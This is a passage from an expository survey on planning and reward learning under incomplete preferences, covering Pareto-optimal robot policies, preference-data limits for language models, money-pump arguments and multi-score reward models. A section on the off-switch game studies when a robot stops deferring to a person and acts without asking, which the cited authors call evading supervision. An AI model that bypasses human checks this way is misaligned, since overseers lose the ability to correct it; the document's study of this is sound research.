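so H is better exactly when $u(p_2) + u(p_3) < 1$. For Bob's goals, the weak order amounts to considering only utilities for which this sum is at most 1, and the weak\* order only those for which it is at least 1. The strong order considers every utility that never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. Any such utility is a sum of non-negative amounts, each awarded to all members of an increasing set, plus a constant. For example, scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 come from awarding one point to $\{p_1\}$, one to $\{p_1,p_2\}$ and one to $\{p_1,p_2,p_3\}$.

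A developer who picks the weak or weak\* order is therefore assuming something about Bob's attitude to risk. The developer can test the assumption by asking whether Bob would rather have a coin flip between his best and worst goals, $p_1$ and $p_4$, or one between the two middle goals. The weak order ranks the first flip higher, the weak\* order ranks the second higher, and the strong order ranks neither above the other. A developer who doesn't know which flip Bob would prefer has a reason to use the strong order.

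The strong order has two drawbacks. It ranks fewer pairs, so it leaves more policies undominated, and Rahmani and colleagues describe its results as conservative. It can also require far more sets. With ten mutually incomparable goals, the weak and weak\* orders each use ten sets, but the strong order uses 1,022, because every subset of the goals is increasing and only the empty and full sets are excluded.

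### Ties and incomparable goals lead to different choices

Suppose the robot has only two policies. One achieves $p_2$ with probability 50 percent, the other achieves $p_3$ with probability 60 percent, and both otherwise end in $p_4$.

If Bob considers $p_2$ and $p_3$ equally good, only the chance of getting one of them matters, so the $p_3$ policy is better, with 60 percent against 50. If they are incomparable, the $p_2$ policy gives $\{p_1,p_2\}$ a probability of 50 percent and $\{p_1,p_3\}$ a probability of 0, while the $p_3$ policy gives them 0 and 60 percent. All three orders use both sets, so neither policy dominates. A developer who recorded Bob's hesitation as a tie would build a robot that always pursues $p_3$, although Bob never said that ten extra percentage points were enough to decide between them.

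By the same reasoning, a policy with a 1 percent chance of $p_2$ and a 99 percent chance of $p_4$ is not dominated by one that makes $p_3$ certain, because it gives $\{p_1,p_2\}$ more probability. The orders use only Bob's ranking, which is compatible with $p_3$ being barely better than $p_4$ and $p_2$ being almost as good as $p_1$. Most people who can't rank two goals would surely object to a 99 percent chance of the worst outcome, but ruling out this policy requires information about how much the goals matter.

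### From a preorder to a planning problem

Rahmani and colleagues turn the search for an undominated policy into a standard planning problem in three steps.

1. Combine the MDP that describes the garden with the preference automaton. Each state of the combined model is a pair: the current situation in the garden and the automaton's current state. When the robot moves, the garden changes according to its usual probabilities and the automaton updates on the events in the new situation. When the run ends, the automaton's state gives the rank of the trace.
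2. Turn each set in the chosen stochastic order into an objective. For $\{p_1,p_2\}$, the objective is to maximise the probability that the run ends in a state ranked $p_1$ or $p_2$. The weak and weak\* orders give Bob's robot three objectives each, and the strong order gives it four.
3. Find policies that are Pareto optimal for these objectives.

They prove that every policy found this way is nondominated under the chosen order. The proof uses the fact that the probability of ending in one of an objective's states equals the probability that the robot's trace belongs to the corresponding set, so comparing the objectives amounts to comparing the distributions. The policy needs no memory in the combined model because the state already includes the automaton's memory, but in the garden itself it depends on what the robot has done so far.

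The theorem assumes that every run ends, which the limited battery guarantees, and that the planner knows the garden's probabilities and Bob's preorder. It holds for any preorder that a preference automaton can represent, and it doesn't require a total ranking of the goals or a number for each one. (The existence of several scores that jointly represent the preorder follows from the multi-utility theorem.)

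Rahmani and colleagues find Pareto-optimal policies by maximising a weighted sum of the objectives. Each final state is then worth the total weight of the sets that contain it. Under the weak order, let $w_1$ be the weight on $\{p_1\}$, $w_2$ the weight on $\{p_1,p_2\}$ and $w_3$ the weight on $\{p_1,p_3\}$, with a total of 1. The four goals are then worth

$$p_1:\; w_1+w_2+w_3 = 1, \qquad p_2:\; w_2, \qquad p_3:\; w_3, \qquad p_4:\; 0.$$

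The planner then works backwards, choosing in each state the action with the highest expected worth. Once someone has fixed the weights, this is planning with a single reward at the end. If all the weights are positive, the resulting policy is Pareto optimal. The robot can also compromise by choosing at random between policies for different weights. Computing every Pareto-optimal policy is generally infeasible, so planners find a sample of them.

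### What the robot does in the garden

In the case study, the robot starts at the left end of the garden's bottom row and can fly for 12 time steps. At each step it stays where it is or heads for a neighbouring cell. The weather is dry at first. The chance of rain is 20 percent at the next step and rises by 20 percentage points at each further step until the rain starts, so it starts within five steps. The rain then stops within another five. The bird roams the south-east of the garden and makes the robot wait whenever they meet.

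Rahmani and colleagues tested a reliable robot, which always reaches the cell it heads for, and an unreliable one, which reaches it with probability 0.7 and may otherwise veer to the side. For both robots, the combined model had 36,649 states and took about five seconds to build. For each stochastic order, they drew 1,000 random sets of weights and computed a policy for each set. No policy dominated another computed for the same order, as the theorem requires.

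The table gives some of the results for the reliable robot under the weak order.

| Weights $w_1$, $w_2$, $w_3$ | Chance of $p_1$ | Chance of $p_2$ | Chance of $p_3$ | Chance of $p_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.428, 0.223, 0.349 | 23.9% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.742, 0.208, 0.050 | 24.0% | 19.2% | 54.7% | 2.1% |
| 0.057, 0.488, 0.455 | 24.0% | 15.8% | 59.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.207, 0.484, 0.309 | 20.1% | 35.7% | 43.2% | 1.0% |
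| 0.466, 0.412, 0.122 | 11.0% | 68.9% | 18.1% | 2.0% |
| 0.141, 0.541, 0.318 | 6.8% | 80.6% | 11.9% | 0.7% |

The chance of $p_1$ never exceeds about 24 percent, because achieving it takes all 12 steps. So the bird must never delay the robot, and the weather must be dry whenever the robot reaches a flower it needs to pollinate.

The weights are hard to interpret as measures of importance. The robot achieves $p_1$ equally often whether $\{p_1\}$ has 74 percent of the weight or 6 percent, because $p_1$ belongs to all three sets and so is worth 1 whatever the weights are. The weights only change how much $p_2$ and $p_3$ are worth relative to $p_1$.

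The garden also makes $p_3$ a more likely result than $p_2$. In the third row, the two goals are worth nearly the same (0.455 and 0.488), but the robot ends with $p_3$ almost four times as often. Rahmani and colleagues explained why in the 2022 version of the study. A robot that aims for $p_1$, pollinates the tulips and then runs out of time has still achieved $p_3$. A robot that starts with daisies or orchids instead can no longer achieve $p_1$, the best goal. Even so, in that version's sample, one set of weights, with most of the weight on $\{p_1,p_2\}$, led to $p_2$ about 100 percent of the time.

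These policies pollinate the garden in very different ways, and none dominates another. The planner has excluded policies that waste opportunities, but Bob's preorder alone can't decide between near-certainty of $p_2$ and a 24 percent chance of $p_1$ with $p_3$ as the usual fallback.

An unreliable robot has less reason to try for $p_1$, since one slip leaves too few steps to achieve it. With equal weights on the objectives, the results are as follows:

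| Robot | Order | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | all three | 24.1% | 5.3% | 69.9% | 0.7% |
| Unreliable | weak | 0.8% | 82.1% | 12.0% | 5.1% |
| Unreliable | strong | 0.2% | 93.1% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Unreliable | weak\* | 0.0% | 95.3% | 0.7% | 4.0% |

The orders differ because equal weights give the goals different values under each one. If $p_1$ is worth 1 and $p_4$ is worth 0, then $p_2$ and $p_3$ are each worth 1/3 under the weak order, 1/2 under the strong order and 2/3 under the weak\* order. The robot gains less by gambling on $p_1$ when $p_2$ and $p_3$ are worth more.

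Equal weights also give $p_2$ and $p_3$ the same value, so the planner treats them as tied when it selects a policy, although the method is meant to keep them incomparable. The incomparability appears only in the range of policies that different weights produce, and a developer who computes one policy with equal weights never sees that range.

### When another player interferes

The robot may face an opponent who tries to stop it, as well as chance events such as rain and birds. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2025) studies games in which two players act at the same time, chance affects the result, and one player's preferences are the reverse of the other's. Strategies are judged by their worst possible outcomes instead of by comparing probabilities.

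One method gives each outcome a number called its rank. Outcomes that no other outcome beats get 0. Once those are removed, the outcomes that no remaining outcome beats get 1, and so on. Bob's goals would get 0, 1, 1 and 2. An algorithm then finds the smallest number $k$ for which the player can guarantee, with probability one, an outcome ranked $k$ or better, whatever the opponent does. Its running time grows with the square of the game's size and in proportion to the number of ranks.

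Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that this single score does not preserve incomparability, and give an example in which two incomparable outcomes get different ranks. They use it because it requires much less computation than several utilities and, they argue, is enough for a worst-case guarantee. Such a guarantee does not account for how likely the worst case is. In Bob's garden, a policy with a 24 percent chance of $p_1$, a 74 percent chance of $p_3$ and a 1 percent chance of $p_4$ would rank below any policy that makes $p_2$ certain.

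In one example, drone A has ten rounds to deliver packages on a 5 by 5 grid while drone B tries to prevent it. Each drone moves as intended with probability 0.8. Drone A prefers delivering package 1 to delivering only package 2 or only package 3. It also prefers delivering both 2 and 3 to delivering only one of them, but it doesn't rank delivering both against delivering package 1. From some starting cells, drone A can guarantee an outcome to which it prefers no other. From others, drone B reaches the packages first and can prevent every delivery. A designer can therefore use the calculation to decide where drone A should start, but not to choose between package 1 and the other two.

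*Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2024) analyses turn-based games without chance. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can get an outcome they strictly prefer by changing only their own strategy. If both players have the same preferences, any pair of strategies is an equilibrium if no reachable outcome is strictly preferred to the one it produces. If their preferences partly agree, the equilibria also depend on whether each player needs the other's help and whether the other is willing to give it.

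Both papers claim that players with opposite preferences reach an equilibrium if each plays a best worst-case strategy. The proofs assume that the two players' ranks add up to the same total for every outcome. This is true for Bob's goals but not for every preorder. Suppose Ann has the preferences $x \succ y \succ z$ and $u \succ v$, with no ranking between the two chains, and Ben has the reverse preferences. Both give $y$ rank 1, for a total of 2, but Ann gives $u$ rank 0 and Ben gives it rank 1, for a total of 1.

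Now suppose Ann can either settle for $y$ or let Ben choose between $u$ and $v$. Each option guarantees her rank 1 or better. Ben can't guarantee himself anything better than rank 1, since Ann may settle for $y$, so planning to choose $u$ minimises his worst rank just as well as planning to choose $v$. If Ann lets him choose and he picks $u$, both have minimised their worst rank, but Ben would do better with $v$. The outcome is therefore not an equilibrium, and the claim fails for strategies that only minimise the worst rank.

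The 2024 paper also claims that every turn-based game of this kind has an equilibrium. Probine, Kulkarni and Topcu (2025), in *Privacy-preserving Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered Temporal Objectives*, give a game that has none when players must not let play continue forever. Two players take turns, either may end the game on their turn, and each wants the other to end it. Since both must use strategies that eventually stop, each can always do better by waiting for the other. Both players can rank the two possible endings, so the lack of an equilibrium comes from the requirement to stop, not from incomparable outcomes.

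Probine and colleagues also give a procedure that works from the preorder instead of ranks. For each possible result $q$, each player reveals the positions from which they could force a result strictly better than $q$. An equilibrium that ends in $q$ needs a path to $q$ that avoids all those positions. The procedure either finds an equilibrium or shows that there is none, unless a player stops it because another answer would reveal private information about their preferences.

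### Who picks from what is left

In the garden experiments, nobody chose among the nondominated policies, because the weights were random. Rahmani and colleagues leave human involvement to future work, and suggest a conversational interface that would elicit people's preferences and help them supervise the planning.

Bob could set the weights himself, but the case study suggests he would struggle to predict their effects. He would probably find it easier to compare a few of the resulting distributions, such as a 24 percent chance of $p_1$ with $p_3$ as the fallback against near-certainty of $p_2$. He could pick one without believing it is better than the other, and his pick wouldn't show that he now ranks $p_2$ against $p_3$. A system that recorded the pick as a preference would be attributing to him a view he hadn't expressed. If nobody asks Bob, the developer's default weights determine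 the policy.

Whoever picks the policy has to keep to that choice while the robot is working. Suppose the robot can try for $p_3$ at once, with a 60 percent chance of success, or fly to the far side of the garden and there try for either $p_2$ or $p_3$, each with a 50 percent chance. A failed attempt ends in $p_4$. The robot flies across because Bob leans towards $p_2$ that morning, but when it arrives he leans towards $p_3$, so it tries for that instead. Neither option was dominated when it was chosen, yet together the two choices gave Bob a 50 percent chance of $p_3$ when he could have had 60. Fixing the weights for the whole run prevents this, because the planner then values each goal the same at every step.

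## Can training on a single reward still give an acceptable policy?

Once someone has fixed the weights in Bob's garden, each goal is worth one number and the robot maximises the average. This suggests a strong objection to the complaint that reward models can't represent preorders. Bob only needs a robot that acts well, and one well-chosen score may lead to a policy he has no reason to reject, even if the score doesn't fully describe his preorder. The objection is largely right, and two proofs show to what extent it holds.

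### Maximising a faithful score

A score is *faithful* if it is a Richter–Peleg representation, which gives better outcomes higher numbers and indifferent outcomes equal numbers. Under the strong stochastic order that Rahmani and colleagues use, one policy dominates another if it gives every increasing set at least as much probability and some increasing set more. If a policy maximises the average of a faithful score, no other policy dominates it.

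To prove this for finitely many ranks, suppose that policy $\pi'$ dominates $\pi$, and let $u$ be a faithful score.

1. Take any score $w$ that never puts a worse outcome above a better one and gives ties equal values, and list its values as $v_0 < v_1 < \dots < v_m$. The outcomes that score $v_i$ or more form an increasing set $X_i$, and
$$\mathbb{E}[w] = v_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} (v_i - v_{i-1})\,P(X_i).$$
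Since $\pi'$ gives each $X_i$ at least as much probability as $\pi$ does, its average of $w$ is at least as high.
2. There is also an increasing set $Y$ to which $\pi'$ gives more probability. Choose a positive $\delta$ no larger than any gap in $u$ between two strictly ranked outcomes, and subtract $\delta$ from the score of everything in $Y$. The result is a score $w$ of the kind in step 1, because anything worse than a member of $Y$ but outside $Y$ was already at least $\delta$ lower.
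3. Adding the $\delta$ back gives
$$\mathbb{E}'[u] - \mathbb{E}[u] = \big(\mathbb{E}'[w] - \mathbb{E}[w]\big) + \delta\,\big(P'(Y) - P(Y)\big) > 0,$$
so $\pi$ did not maximise $u$.

Without the condition on ties, training can favor a needlessly risky policy. Bob is indifferent between $td$ and $to$, but suppose a score gives 3 to $td$, 4 to $to$, and 0 to a run with no visits. A policy that achieves $to$ 80 percent of the time and otherwise visits nothing averages 3.2, which beats the 3 points for achieving $td$ every time. The robot would then accept a 20 percent chance of Bob's worst goal with no benefit to him.

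The guarantee also depends on the order. The weak order ranks H above G in the earlier comparison of distributions, but a faithful score with $u(p_1) = 1$, $u(p_4) = 0$ and $u(p_2) + u(p_3) > 1$ selects G.

### Every nondominated policy has a score

Conversely, if the MDP is finite, every run ends and the robot may randomise, then every policy that is nondominated under the strong order maximises the average of some faithful score. Suppose Bob's robot can choose among three policies or randomise between them.

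| Policy | Chance of $p_2$ | Chance of $p_3$ | Chance of $p_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| L | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| M | 30% | 30% | 40% |

None of the three policies dominates another, and no mixture dominates any of them. If $p_4$ is worth 0, the best policy depends only on the ratio $u(p_2)/u(p_3)$. K is best when the ratio is at least 1.5, M when it is between 1 and 1.5, and L when it is at most 1. So each policy is optimal under some score, but no single score makes all three optimal. A score that leads to M doesn't show that K and L were also acceptable.

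The general proof constructs the score from the policy.

1. For each policy, list the probabilities it gives to the increasing sets. The robot can randomise among finitely many deterministic policies, so the achievable lists form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners.
2. Let $q$ be the list for a nondominated policy. No move from $q$ within the polytope raises one entry without lowering another.
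3. The directions in which one can move from $q$, with all their positive multiples, form a closed cone. By step 2, the cone contains no direction whose entries are all non-negative and add up to 1. Those directions form a closed, bounded, convex set, so a hyperplane strictly separates them from the cone. The hyperplane supplies a weight $w_X > 0$ for each increasing set $X$, such that no move from $q$ raises the weighted sum.
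4. Give each outcome the total weight of the increasing sets that contain it. The policy maximises the average of this score. If $x \succ y$, then $x$ belongs to every increasing set that contains $y$, and also to the set of everything at least as good as $x$, which doesn't contain $y$. So $x$ scores higher. Indifferent outcomes belong to the same sets and score the same.

If the robot cannot randomise, a policy can be undominated without being selected by any faithful score. Suppose the robot has three policies. The first achieves $p_2$ with probability 60 percent, the second achieves $p_3$ with probability 60 percent, and the third achieves each with probability 25 percent. All three otherwise end in $p_4$. None of these policies dominates another, but no faithful score selects the third, because $0.25\,(u(p_2) + u(p_3))$ is always less than the larger of $0.6\,u(p_2)$ and $0.6\,u(p_3)$.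 If the robot can toss a fair coin to choose between the first two, it achieves $p_2$ and $p_3$ with probability 30 percent each, and that policy dominates the third.

A developer who optimises one reward exactly can therefore reach any policy that a planner with the full preorder could recommend under the strong order. A reward model's failure to represent Bob's preorder doesn't by itself lead to bad behaviour.

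### What the score settles without asking

The score still has to be chosen, and in RLHF it comes from the fitting procedure. Suppose raters who share Bob's preferences must pick one goal from each pair. They pick the strictly better goal 90 percent of the time and split evenly between $p_2$ and $p_3$. If all six pairs appear equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives $p_2$ and $p_3$ the same score. If the pairs $p_1$–$p_2$ and $p_3$–$p_4$ appear three times as often as the others, $p_3$ scores about 0.1 higher than $p_2$, and the robot follows L. If $p_1$–$p_3$ and $p_2$–$p_4$ appear three times as often instead, $p_2$ scores about 0.1 higher, and the robot follows M. Both policies are nondominated, so the guarantee holds, but the choice between them depends on how often each pair was compared rather than on Bob's preferences.

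A robot with only the scores also can't determine when to consult Bob, since a gap of 0.1 could mean either that he slightly prefers one goal or that he can't rank them. A planner that keeps the preorder can list K, L and M and let him choose.

The guarantee also assumes that training maximises the average score exactly. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model prevents this. If a model can give any answer $y$ to a prompt, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

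$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose two answers have scores 1 and 0, and the starting model gives each half the time. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives the worse answer 27 percent of the time, and a model that always gave the better one would dominate it. With $\beta = 0.2$, the share falls to 0.7 percent. But developers can't simply shrink $\beta$, because the penalty protects against errors in the reward model.

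Small errors in the learned score do limited damage. Suppose the learned score is within $\varepsilon$ of some faithful score everywhere, and strictly ranked outcomes differ by at least $\delta$ in the faithful score. If the trained policy maximises the learned score, its average on the faithful score is at most $2\varepsilon$ below the best. By step 3 of the first proof, a policy that dominates it can raise the probability of an increasing set by at most $2\varepsilon/\delta$. With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for Bob's goals and errors of up to 0.05, that is 10 percentage points. The bound becomes useless once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\delta/2$. In the earlier four-parcel example, uneven data led the fit to reverse a strict preference, so a robot could pick a delivery that every rater would recognise as worse.

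### A ranking doesn't fix the distances

Being nondominated is a low standard, since even the earlier policy with a 99 percent chance of $p_4$ met it. Ruling out such policies requires *cardinal* information about how much better one outcome is than another, but comparisons are *ordinal* and show only which outcome is better.

The same problem arises for someone who ranks every pair. If Bob ranks his goals $p_1 \succ p_2 \succ p_3 \succ p_4$, the scores 3, 2, 1, 0 and 10, 2, 1, 0 both fit his comparisons, but a guaranteed $p_2$ beats a coin flip between $p_1$ and $p_4$ only under the first set.

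Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, measure how much worse this can make a language model. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of answering strategies, called circuits, and post-training as learning which one to use for each query. The model can't tell all queries apart, so it must often use one strategy for many queries. Choosing that strategy resembles an election in which the queries are voters and the strategies are candidates.

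Their opening example has three queries that the model can't distinguish. The following utilities fit it.

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

A strategy earns two Borda points for each query on which it comes first and one for each on which it comes second. Bradley–Terry training on evenly sampled pairs ranks options by their Borda points, as the earlier parcel fit showed, so it picks A even though C is the best by a wide margin. C never comes first but always does nearly as well as the winner. If C scored 0.1 on each query instead of 0.9, the comparisons would be the same, but A would be the right choice.

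No other way of using the comparisons avoids the problem. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any training method, there is a utility for which the trained model falls far short of the best model that training could have reached. The ratio between their utilities grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies, even if the method has noiseless answers to every possible comparison and unlimited computing power. However, this is a worst-case result that requires far more queries than strategies or internal representations. A model that could recognise each query and give it its own best strategy would need only the ranking.

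Noise in people's choices can supply some of the missing information. If the chance of choosing one answer over another follows the usual Bradley–Terry formula, differences in utility can be recovered from choice rates. These differences are enough to find the best strategy, since adding a constant to every utility for one query doesn't change which strategy is best. Zhao and colleagues show that this fails under a slightly different rule, in which people choose answer $i$ over answer $j$ with probability $u_i/(u_i + u_j)$. Utilities of 0.2 and 0.1 then produce the same choice probabilities as utilities of 0.8 and 0.4, so the choices don't show which queries matter more, and the worst-case ratio grows in proportion to the number of strategies. A developer who relies on noise needs to know how it relates to strength of preference, and Zhao and colleagues consider the usual assumption mostly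 unverifiable.

They argue that reasoning models face this problem in practice, with backtracking as the compromise candidate. A model that often stops to recheck its work catches more mistakes overall, but on any single question the rechecking is usually unnecessary. For each of 50 questions in mathematics and reasoning, they generated two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose as an annotator would. It chose the direct answer for a substantial majority of the questions, under both standard and minimal labelling instructions. This shows that comparisons can penalise a useful habit, but a language model stood in for the annotators, and the researchers didn't train a model on the resulting labels.

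A few numeric ratings would help a great deal. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the loss within a constant factor using a number of ratings proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of strategies. Raters could, for instance, flag especially bad answers or say how strong a preference is. They could also call a tie unless one answer is much better, which works when success is close to all-or-nothing.

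None of this involves incomparability, because each query in the model has a single utility that ranks every answer. A developer could use ratings to measure how much worse C is than A, but not to find Bob's exchange rate between $p_2$ and $p_3$, because he doesn't have one.

### An assistant that may defer

If the exchange rate is missing, the assistant could leave the decision to the person. Benavoli and colleagues argue that forcing people to rank everything undermines an assistant's reason to defer. They start from the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. A robot has found a new action $x$ that might improve on the status quo $o$. It can carry out $x$ at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then allows $x$ or switches the robot off. The robot aims only to maximise the person's utility, which it must infer from their comparisons.

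Suppose doing nothing yields $o$, which is worth 0, and the robot assigns equal probability to $x$ being worth 10 or −6. Acting at once then yields 2 on average. A person who never errs would allow $x$ only when it is worth 10, so deferring to them yields 5 on average. Deferring to such a person always yields the larger of the two values, so on average it does at least as well as either acting at once or doing nothing.

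The case for deferring is weaker when the person makes mistakes. If the person picks the wrong option with probability $e$, deferring averages $5 - 8e$, so acting at once is better if $e$ exceeds 37.5 percent. If the robot is certain that $x$ is worth 2, deferring yields only $2(1-e)$, so any chance of error makes it worse than acting. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a robot must represent its own uncertainty to defer to a fallible person. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, robots that used a single best estimate of the utility, which is what an ordinary reward model gives, never deferred, but robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

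Forced comparisons enter because they make a consistent person look fallible. Suppose a person judges by two utilities and, when forced to choose, weighs them by a weight that varies a little from one question to the next, with mean $t$ and a spread set by $s$. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the advantages of $x$ over $y$ on the two utilities. Benavoli and colleagues show that for large $s$

$$P(x \text{ chosen}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{t\Delta_1 + (1-t)\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|}\right), \qquad \tau^2 = \frac{t(1-t)}{s},$$

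where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take $t = 0.5$ and $s = 25$, so that $\tau = 0.1$. If $x$ is ahead by 0.5 on both utilities, the person always chooses it. If $x$ is ahead by 3 on one and behind by 2 on the other, the weighted advantage is still 0.5, but the person chooses $x$ only 84 percent of the time. A robot that assumes a single utility treats those reversals as errors, and if it is also certain of its estimate, it stops deferring.

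Benavoli and colleagues describe this as evading supervision, a strong term for a robot that acts without asking. The argument also needs both conditions, because a robot that tracks its uncertainty may still defer to a person who seems error-prone. Forced choice therefore lowers the value of deferring but doesn't remove it.

They propose letting people say "incomparable" and giving the robot a vector of utilities. They assume that the person keeps $o$ unless $x$ is better, and claim that deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, but this isn't true in general. Let $o$ be worth $(0, 0)$, and let $x$ be worth either $(10, -1)$ or $(-1, 10)$ with equal probability. The person can't rank $x$ against $o$ in either case and so keeps $o$, which means deferring yields $(0, 0)$. Acting at once yields $(4.5, 4.5)$ on average, which is better on both utilities. The proof applies the argument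 about averages to each utility separately, but that argument holds only if the person's choice yields the larger value on each utility, and here it doesn't.

The claim holds if the person decides in advance how to respond to every case and chooses a nondominated plan, provided they share the robot's probabilities. In the example, "always allow $x$" is one such plan, and it does exactly as well as acting immediately. So deferring remains safe for people who don't rank everything, but only if they judge their decisions together instead of one at a time.

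### Is it irrational to leave pairs unranked?

If a rational person would rank every pair of outcomes, Bob might be better off with a reward model that ranks the pairs he can't. The main argument that rationality requires a complete ranking is the *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by their own standards. The parcel customer prefers the late parcel $a'$ to the later $a$ but can't rank the dented parcel $b$ against either, so they might swap $a'$ for $b$ and then $b$ for $a$, which leaves them with a parcel they like less than the one they started with.

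1. The customer holds $a'$.
2. A trader offers $b$ in exchange. The customer ranks neither above the other, so they may accept.
3. The trader then offers $a$ in exchange for $b$. Again neither is better, so the customer may accept.
4. The customer now holds $a$, which they rank strictly below the $a'$ they could have kept.

A person with cyclic preferences faces a worse version of this problem, because they strictly prefer every trade and so have a reason to accept it. The parcel customer has no such reason and could refuse either trade. The argument therefore needs the further premise that rational preferences shouldn't even permit such a loss.

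Robert Aumann rejected the conclusion in 1962. He doubted completeness both as a description of how people behave and as a requirement of rationality. Drago and colleagues report that he thought forcing someone to decide when they can't choose violates their rationality. Benavoli and colleagues offer a defence based on consistency. They require that a person who narrows down a set of options in stages end with the same shortlist as one who considers them all at once, and people who choose by several utilities can meet this condition. From $a$, $a'$ and $b$, the customer's shortlist is always $a'$ and $b$. But the condition applies to shortlists, and the money pump works on someone who has to pick one item from a shortlist and then forgets the others.

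Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that people with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps by never choosing anything they rank strictly below an option they have already turned down. If the customer remembers giving up $a'$ for $b$, they can follow this rule and refuse $a$. Also in 2023, Sami Petersen developed a formal rule for such agents, under which they never carry out a plan strictly worse than another they could have followed.

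Johan Gustafsson defends the money pump in his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*. He holds that whether a choice is rational should depend only on the options still available. Under Thornley's rule, two customers with the same preferences can both hold $b$ and face the same offer of $a$, but only the one who gave up $a'$ has to refuse it. Gustafsson considers this arbitrary. Defenders of the rule can reply that people who follow through on plans treat their past choices as relevant all the time. Experiments can't settle this dispute because it is about what rationality requires.

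To avoid the money pump, a customer only has to act in a way that some complete ranking could produce in that series of trades. A customer who never ends up with $a$ follows a nondominated plan, and by the second proof above, every such plan maximises some faithful score. If they keep $a'$, they act like someone who ranks it above $b$, and if they swap once and stop, they act like someone who ranks $b$ above $a'$. They don't have to follow the same ranking in the next series or believe that one parcel is better.

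In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell challenge this position. They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each hold a veto, and argue that the members can often all gain by giving up some vetoes in advance. For example, a committee with one member for each utility would block the robot's proposal $x$ in both cases and get $(0, 0)$, but would average $(4.5, 4.5)$ if it agreed beforehand to allow $x$ in both. The more decisions such an agent plans together, the more it can gain by using a fixed exchange rate between the utilities.

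This is a reason for Bob to choose a trade-off between $p_2$ and $p_3$ before the robot flies, as a planner does when it fixes the weights for a whole run. A Bradley–Terry fit also produces a trade-off, but that one depends on how often raters happened to see each pair, so this argument doesn't support accepting it.

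## How far do these extensions reach for language models and agents?

To train a chatbot or a software agent on preferences like Bob's, a developer would need labels that allow "incomparable", a model that can represent a preorder, and a way to turn text and tool use into events. Training would have to produce several policies, or one with adjustable settings, and the system would need a rule for when to ask the user. Tests would also have to reward the system for leaving the right pairs unranked. No published system appears to do all of this, though many of the parts exist separately, mostly built for other purposes.

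### Labels for pairs that people can't rank

*Command A* (2025), a report on a Cohere language model, describes a typical way of comparing models. Annotators score each of two answers from 1 to 5 and choose one of five verdicts: either answer is much better, either is slightly better, or the two tie. The win rate counts a tie as half a win, so 800 ties and an even split of 800 decisive votes both give 50 percent. An annotator who can't weigh a fuller answer against a more cautious one has to choose a tie or prefer one answer.

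*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) comes closer by adding a fourth label, "both bad / cannot judge", to "A", "B" and "tie". But this label covers wrong and malformed answers as well as pairs that the annotator can't judge reliably. Annotators are also instructed to put correctness first and to consider length, fluency and politeness only when the answers otherwise tie. Like the parcel customer's rule of putting condition first, this settles most conflicts between criteria in advance. The researchers used these labels to audit answers, not to train a reward model.

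Drago and colleagues' four-label method trains rewards on an "incomparable" label, but only in a small grid world with a simulated rater. No developer appears to have trained a language model's reward model on such a label. If the aim is only an acceptable policy, a single well-chosen score can produce one, so Benavoli and colleagues go too far in calling the current alignment procedure "flawed from the start" for forcing a choice.

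### Several scores and adjustable policies

Reward models with several outputs are common. In Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and a separate model learns each. Training then maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. ArmoRM, which Haoxiang Wang and colleagues released in 2024, predicts 19 ratings of an answer. A small additional network computes a weight for each rating from the prompt, and the weighted ratings are added to give a single score.

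Adding the separate ratings into one score removes the incomparability they could have expressed. A developer could instead keep them separate and apply the multi-utility rule, which ranks one answer above another only if it is at least as good on every rating.

With 19 ratings, this rule would leave too many pairs of answers unranked. If each rating were equally likely to favour either answer, independently of the others, one answer would lead on all 19 in only about one pair in 262,000. Real ratings are correlated, so this would happen more often, but a tiny error in one rating can still make a clear preference look like a conflict. A usable model would need fewer ratings or some allowance for noise.

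Developers can also produce a range of policies without fully training a model for each set of reward weights. In *Rewarded Soups* (2023), Alexandre Ramé and colleagues fine-tune one copy of a model for each reward, then average the copies' parameters in whatever proportions the user wants. *Rewards-in-Context* (2024), by Rui Yang and colleagues, puts the desired reward levels into the prompt, so one model can serve many trade-offs. Either method would let a user choose between policies that the preorder leaves unranked. But both start from separate rewards that the developer has to supply, not from a preorder.

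Another way to store several rankings is to assume that each choice follows one of them, picked at random. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, apply this idea to the choices of language models themselves. They fit a mixture of Bradley–Terry models and a noise term to repeated comparisons from seven language models on four tasks. The mixture often explained inconsistencies in the choices better than a single utility did.

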